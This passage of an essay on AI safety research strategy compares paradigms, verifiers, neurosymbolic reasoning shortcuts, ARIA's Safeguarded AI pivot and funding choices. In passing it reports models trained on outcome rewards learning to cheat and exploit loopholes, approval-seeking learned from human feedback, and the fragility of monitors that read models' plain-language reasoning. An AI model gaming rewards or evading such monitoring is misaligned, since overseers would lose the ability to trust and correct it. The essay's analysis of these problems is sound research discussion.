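The main objection to the verifier is the computing resources it needs. In König and colleagues' tests on cart-pole, with a tree and four state variables, 40 of 48 VESPA runs ran out of memory. One reply is that an AI can search for the proof, since people need to trust only the checker. An AI could also design a simple controller that is easier to verify than the AI itself, although the guarantee would then cover only that controller. Where a full guarantee is infeasible, Marra, Genevès and colleagues suggest weaker ones in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), such as limits on probabilities, proofs about single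 components, or guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about components extend to the whole system.

### Learning a specification from examples

Hospital staff may find it easier to judge cases than to write rules. Leech and colleagues propose using ILP to turn such judgments into a specification. Staff would label some of the robot's past actions as safe or unsafe, and the learner might return this:

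```
unsafe(enter(Room)) :- occupied(Room), night.
unsafe(enter(Room)) :- isolation(Room).
```

A nurse reading the first rule would notice that it forbids urgent deliveries at night, and an engineer could add an exception. The corrected rules could then go to a verifier, or to another learning system that accepts logical constraints, such as some graph neural networks. ILP would not have to recognise images or steer the robot, so its weaknesses at those tasks would matter less. Because the labels come from people rather than from the program under test, a faulty program couldn't mislead the learner as it misled GPT-5.5.

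The proposal still depends on the examples. If no labelled case involves an operating theatre, the rules may leave theatres out, and every later proof will have the same gap. The proposal also needs symbolic facts, because ILP does.

### What happens to the traits in a hybrid

Newer work on *neurosymbolic* models, which combine neural networks with logic, supports the warning from Leech and colleagues that hybrids tend to lose the symbolic side's advantages. These models tend to lose the transparency and verifiability of symbolic methods unless certain conditions hold. Marra and colleagues consider such a model interpretable by design if its symbolic reasoning is simple enough and its symbols mean what people think they mean. Even then, people can follow how the answer came from the symbols but not how the network produced the symbols. The reasoning can be partly opaque too. *Generative Interpretability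 via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes NLProlog's proof as readable steps that each rely on an opaque score for how similar two pieces of text are.

The condition about meaning is easy to break. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a hybrid obeys its rules while its symbols stand for the wrong things. This can happen whenever nobody labels the symbols directly during training. Marra and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may classify every pedestrian as a red light, since the car stops either way. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

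Training a network to make correct driving decisions does not ensure that it correctly reports what is in the street. A street can have a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither, and the car should go only when there is neither. The network must therefore report that case correctly, but in each of the other three it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car still stops. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right. One is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. If the training also includes ambulances, only four of the 27 remain, and all four report pedestrians correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and provides an algorithm for checking whether any shortcut is possible.

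A proof alone can't detect the problem. A verifier could prove that the ambulance always stops when the symbol `pedestrian` is true, and the ambulance with the wrong symbols would still pass. Labelling the symbols during training helps, but it removes one attraction of hybrids, their ability to learn from final answers alone.

Leech and colleagues are too pessimistic about robustness to distribution shift. Marra and colleagues cite a hybrid that trained on short additions and handled longer ones better than purely neural models did. It also did better on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks than it had seen in training. In these tasks the same rules apply at every size, so a model that has the rules doesn't need to relearn them for larger problems. The advantage would disappear if the rules changed.

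### Which combinations keep a trait

A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network has the structure of a tree but copies the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. A tree trained to imitate the CoinRun agent would also run past the coin. The tree's structure can make such a mistake easier to find, but imitation can't correct a goal that the network learned wrongly.

A VIPER tree or a proved program stays verifiable because no unverified model takes part in its decisions. Verifying the trees doesn't verify the drones' networks, because the trees only approximate them. A *shield* is another way to keep a network in charge. This separate component blocks any action that would break a stated rule, so it can enforce the rule without anyone verifying the network. It must run whenever the system does, and Marra and colleagues note that its guarantees still depend on assumptions about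 perception and the environment.

The hospital may benefit more from an electronic switch on each "do not enter" sign than from a better proof, because the robot would no longer need a neural network to read the signs.

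## What the comparisons can contribute to research strategy

Researchers and funders have to guess which paradigm will dominate AI in ten years. A project on predictors, logic programs or language models can take years, and its value depends on what kind of AI people are using when it ends.

Some researchers want to develop a safer paradigm. If rewarding outcomes teaches models to cheat, then models trained this way will learn to exploit another loophole after developers close the first. Replacing the training, as Bengio's Scientist AI proposal would, might take less work in the end. Few people work on replacements, so one more team could make a big difference.

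Others want to align the leading paradigm, because a safe system protects nobody if everyone uses a different one. This also lets them test their ideas on the systems that might do the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, takes this approach and explicitly assumes that frontier AI development will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.

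A more defensive strategy is to protect the leading paradigm's safe features while they last. Monitors can read the reasoning of language models that reason in plain words, and keeping this feature takes far less work than inventing a new kind of AI. But the feature is fragile. Google damaged it in one small training run with a misplaced penalty, and a switch to models that pass lists of numbers between steps could eliminate it.

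Developers could also slow down until they understand the current paradigm better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports one of these drawbacks, that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If Bengio is right about where the danger comes from, that would shift effort from the safer part of training to the riskier part.

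The remaining strategy is to spread effort over several paradigms because nobody knows which will come next. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* recommends that outside funders support different approaches from the companies, so that a single wrong assumption can't undermine all the research. However, a budget divided among five paradigms may be too small to achieve anything in any of them.

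Much of the disagreement is about whether a safer paradigm could compete, and whether today's safety results would still be useful if the paradigm changed.

### Horses and cars

Jon Gauthier named the second problem the *paradigmatic gap* in 2018. In the 1890s, more than 100,000 horses worked in New York, and their manure seriously threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, making that work irrelevant and creating new problems, such as exhaust fumes.

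Safety research could go to waste in the same way if the problem it addresses disappears, or if the problem remains but the old solution no longer fits. Gauthier's example of the second case was collisions, which happened with both horses and cars, but the measures against runaway horses looked nothing like airbags and stop lights.

When Krakovna and Leike discussed the argument with an audience in London later that year, they replied that someone in the horse era could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts for carriages, and could have planned for cars by imagining extremely fast horses. London put up a traffic signal for horse-drawn traffic in 1868, so stop lights are a poor example for Gauthier's case. Krakovna and Leike accepted that some of this foresight would have been wasted. For instance, people might have worried about what high speeds do to the human body.

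Gauthier also listed assumptions of current machine learning that might not last. Krakovna and Leike rated each on how heavily safety research relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They called the ratings quick intuitive judgments. Eight years later, one can compare some of the ratings with what happened.

| Assumption | Krakovna and Leike in 2018 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
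| Agents learn from reward | relied on heavily, and they would be very surprised if general AI did without it | holds in part, since developers add reinforcement learning after training on text |
| Agents choose from a discrete set of actions | relied on heavily, but less likely to last | holds for language models, which pick each word or part of a word from a fixed list |
| Designers know what each action does | unsure of the meaning, and read it as a fixed set of actions | fails for agents that write and run their own programs |
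| Systems optimise separate tasks | Krakovna took this to mean training from scratch for each task, Leike to mean having some objective, such as human approval | fails on Krakovna's reading, holds on Leike's |
| Learning adjusts a set of parameters step by step | much safety research doesn't depend on it | holds |
| Training ends before use begins | handy for prototypes and easy to relax | mostly holds |
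| The agent is separate from its environment (added by the audience) | relied on heavily, moderately likely to last | weaker where an agent can edit the software that runs it |

Krakovna and Leike's strongest expectation, about reinforcement learning, has held up well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when the leading companies began to focus on reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, and Krakovna and Leike defined it so broadly that their expectation would have been hard to prove wrong. Of the assumptions they relied on, they trusted discrete actions least, but that assumption has also held so far.

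Most of the assumptions on Gauthier's list still hold, but that doesn't refute the argument, because Gauthier expected them to become obsolete within decades and only eight years have passed. People can plan for the failure of an assumption only if they know they are making it, and the list missed the assumption behind the biggest change. Nobody wrote down that agents start out knowing nothing, and the field's main agents now start from a model trained on much of the internet. Only Krakovna's interpretation of "separate tasks" comes close to stating that assumption.

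### Which results survived the last change

The move from game-playing agents to language models gives a small test of whether safety results carry over.

Learning from human feedback carried over best. Researchers developed it as a safety technique and, in a well-known 2017 experiment, used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. It later became a standard way to train chatbots. The method needs only outputs that people can compare and a model that can learn from the comparisons, so it worked for text as well as for robot movements. Its main weakness also carried over, since a model rewarded for approval still learns to seek it.

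The proofs about safe interruptibility have carried over much less, because they don't cover the policy-search methods that developers mostly use on language models. The off-switch game is somewhere in between. Çağatan and Zhao ran it on language models, but the best score came from a model that had misunderstood the game, so the score didn't measure what it was meant to.

In these examples, results that depend less on how the model works inside last longer. The examples are few and hand-picked, but the pattern makes sense and agrees with Gauthier's advice to look for problems and solutions that matter whether or not a given assumption holds. A researcher can apply that advice before starting a project. For example, a relay that cuts a hospital robot's motors works whether or not the robot uses a decision tree, whereas a method for editing one leaf of the tree is useless if the next robot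 doesn't have one.

Gauthier's reviewers also suggested that safety research might itself change the paradigm. For example, trying to build a vision system that withstands every attack with stickers and graffiti could lead to a new kind of vision system. Gauthier thought this possible but would have called much of this work simply better machine learning. Under either description, the safer paradigm would be adopted because it was also more useful.

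### Where the effort goes

Little is known about how safety research divides among paradigms. In 2020, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues surveyed research papers and news items from AITopics, an archive run by a leading association of AI researchers, and found that safety research leaned towards certain paradigms. They also found that researchers did too little to anticipate future paradigms, and urged researchers to state which artefacts and techniques each safety issue applies to. The survey predates the spread of chatbots, so its findings on how research is divided are out of date.

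*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* has more recent figures, counting 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned better use of human feedback, 19 mechanistic interpretability, 10 robustness and 9 safety evaluations. Two concerned "safety by design", meaning new ways to build intrinsically safe systems, for example with formal proofs of their behaviour.

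Two papers out of 80 is very few, but the count leaves out universities, nonprofits and unpublished work. Each paper was also placed only in the category that fitted best, which can hide research on changing the model. For example, OpenAI's 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers (Gao et al.) would probably count as interpretability, although it is also an attempt to build a different sort of network.

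The same review assesses what companies stand to gain from each line of research in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. Human feedback scores well because it makes chatbots more helpful. According to the review, the incentive to work on safety by design probably won't grow much, so that line may progress slowly without money from governments, universities or philanthropists. But a shortage of papers isn't enough to justify more funding, because researchers may have avoided the approach, as with ILP, because they thought it wouldn't work.

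### A government programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to fill part of this gap with its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million in public money. The programme's first plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), applied the idea of guaranteed safe AI through a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI agent act only within limits that people had agreed and a computer had checked.

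The programme had three parts, each meant to answer a common doubt. The first would build tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, because many people think nobody can specify safety in the real world. The second would fund machine learning, because people doubted that a provably safe system could perform well enough to compete. The third would put such a system to work somewhere like an electricity grid, because people doubted that anyone would use it.

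Dalrymple's plan built on deep learning rather than replacing it. He wanted to fine-tune copies of existing frontier models to describe the world mathematically, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. Even so, he was more precise than most about how competitive a safer approach has to be. He thought developers might agree to hold back unconstrained AI if the safe route took less than 15 years and, along the way, earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would.

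These thresholds come from a simplified game. Dalrymple estimated that people currently perceive the figures as 30 years and 3%, at which no player wants to cooperate. If the programme persuaded them that the figures were 13 years and 6%, the game would become a *stag hunt*, in which cooperating is rational for each player if the others cooperate too. The programme therefore had to change expectations as well as produce technology, and its success depended on how long rival companies and countries were willing to wait.

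In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for the machine learning organisation, which ARIA planned to base in the United Kingdom, and named Bengio as the programme's scientific director. But in November, shortly before applications for the main funding phase closed, ARIA stopped the selection. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because ordinary progress would soon supply many of the abilities it was meant to develop. Dalrymple already thought that probably no applicant would win, and quickly agreed when a colleague suggested stopping at once.

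The programme next dropped a planned round on systems such as power grids and moved to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI before developers made dangerous general-purpose models openly available, but developers released such models first. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the tools. It attributes the change to the pace of AI and to politics, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to have AI agents write software, hardware designs and scientific models along with proofs, and it has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

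ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have tested whether a safer kind of AI can compete, so the cancellation doesn't prove that it can't. The forecast behind the decision looks sound for writing programs with proofs, where language models have improved a great deal. It is less convincing for another cancelled aim, training networks that are easy to verify. General progress gives companies models that are better at programming and mathematics, but companies have no obvious commercial reason to make their networks easier to verify.

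The part that grew is the part that depends least on any paradigm, since a proof checker works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But the programme still faces the question of transfer. Ammann notes that how much the tools can get out of AI agents depends on how reliable and well aligned those agents are, and lists as an open question whether alignment methods will still work after a change of paradigm.

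### Could a small group catch up?

Kaplan's figures might encourage anyone with a better idea and little money. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. On the rough assumption that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. That is four times what LawZero had raised by April 2026, but far less than the billions that Wiblin mentioned.

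A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the word "most" allows for the strongest models having used more. A larger problem is that the final training run is only a small part of the cost. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of ARIA's £18 million in about five hours. Much of the money may go on serving customers, but some pays for experiments. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

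Experiments matter because researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

A group with a tenth of a large company's researchers and a thousandth of its computing power would progress at 0.1^0.55 × 0.001^0.45, or about 1.3%, of the company's pace. In a year, it would make the progress that the company makes in under five days. The formula wasn't made for such an extreme comparison, and a small group can borrow published methods, but methods that companies have spent years tuning for transformers may not suit the alternative.

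Small experiments can also be misleading. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements have little or no benefit in small training runs but a growing benefit in large ones. A new paradigm could therefore perform worse than transformers at the sizes a university can afford but better at larger ones. It could just as easily outperform them at small sizes and then fall behind, as alternatives to simply making networks larger often have.

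A paradigm that trains predictors without reinforcement learning would also need another way to gain the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan shows that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings differed, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

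A small group is unlikely to scale an alternative paradigm to the frontier alone. It could show that its method keeps improving across several model sizes, and a company or government might then pay for the large training run. It could also compete in a narrower market. Interpretable models already match black-box models on some tabular datasets, and a bank choosing a credit model doesn't need general abilities such as writing software.

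Cheap training would help careless developers as well. If a good model costs $140 million instead of billions, more groups can afford to build one with the usual methods. More developers would then have to adopt a safer paradigm before it reduced the risk by much, because careful developers can't prevent an accident at a careless one.

### A funding choice in numbers

Suppose a foundation has £20 million and must choose between a new paradigm and better safety methods for language models. It could estimate the value of each as

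value = (chance of adoption) × (risk reduction if adopted) + (value of results that transfer)

Here, risk reduction is the drop, in percentage points, in the chance of a severe AI accident. The last term covers results that help even if nobody adopts the project's main product. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Project | Chance of adoption | Risk reduction if adopted | Results that transfer | Value |
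|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paradigm | 5% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Safety methods for language models | 80% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The new paradigm removes ten times as much risk if people adopt it, but the second project still ranks higher. The foundation can test how firm that ranking is by calculating how much each estimate for the new paradigm would have to rise to make the two projects equal.

| Estimate for the new paradigm | First guess | Needed for a tie | Plausible range |
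|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 5% | 8% | 1% to 15% |
| Risk reduction if adopted | 10 | 16 | 5 to 12 |
| Results that transfer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |

Only the chance of adoption could change the foundation's decision by itself. The foundation therefore needs to know whether the new paradigm can compete, and it would learn little of use from another demonstration that the paradigm is safe.

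A pilot study might help the foundation estimate the chance of adoption. Suppose the true chance is either 15% or 1%, and the expected chance is 5%, so the probability that the higher figure is right is 2 in 7. If a pilot could reveal which figure is right, the foundation would switch to the new paradigm in 2 cases out of 7 and gain 0.7 each time (1.6 instead of 0.9). The average gain of 0.2 would raise the expected value from 0.9 to 1.1. If value is proportional to money spent, a reliable pilot would be worth up to about 18% of the budget.

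The table still leaves out what happens if the foundation does nothing. An AI company might develop the same safety methods anyway because they make its products better. If the chance of that is one in three, the grant's real value falls to 0.6 and the projects tie. If the chance is higher, the new paradigm is worth more, provided that nobody else would fund it. ARIA used similar reasoning when it stopped funding abilities it expected the companies to produce. For the same reason, the review of company incentives may be more useful to a funder than the count of papers.

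Under the assumptions so far, the best project should get the whole budget. Splitting the money makes sense if the first half of each grant achieves more than the second. For instance, the first £10 million might achieve two-thirds of a project's value, which is 0.4 for the new paradigm and 0.6 for the language model methods. Splitting the budget then gives 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the best single grant. But if £10 million is too little to test the new paradigm at a meaningful size, that half achieves nothing, and the split gives only 0.6. Whether to diversify therefore depends on the cost of the smallest useful experiment, which may be very high for a new kind of AI.

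The estimates also depend on one another. Making a system safer by restricting what it can do lowers its chance of adoption, as with Nayebi's agent, which must ask permission before every action. Someone who estimates safety and adoption separately could easily multiply the safety of the restricted version by the chance of adoption of a less restricted one.

### What researchers should report

Most comparisons between paradigms give a funder too little to fill in even this simple table. To be useful, a comparison should state:

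- **What differed.** This means the representation, the training signal, the surrounding system or the deployment, and whether the other three stayed the same.
- **How capable the models were.** A model that can't do the task may look safe.
- **The spread within each paradigm.** An average alone doesn't show how much the systems or training runs differ.
- **The cost.** Extra computation, lost accuracy and expert time all affect the chance of adoption.
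- **The trend with size.** Results at three or four sizes show whether an advantage is growing or shrinking, which one small model can't.
- **The assumptions.** If the result needs symbolic inputs, a fixed list of actions or access to written reasoning, a reader can judge whether it would survive a change of paradigm.

Gao and colleagues came close to this standard with their sparse transformers. They compared models of equal ability and reported how much extra computation the sparse ones needed and the size at which they became hard to keep readable. The method needs at least 100 times the computation, so the chance that frontier developers will adopt it as it stands is close to zero. The case for funding more of this work therefore rests almost entirely on the last term of the formula, in particular on whether small readable models can help people understand the ordinary ones.
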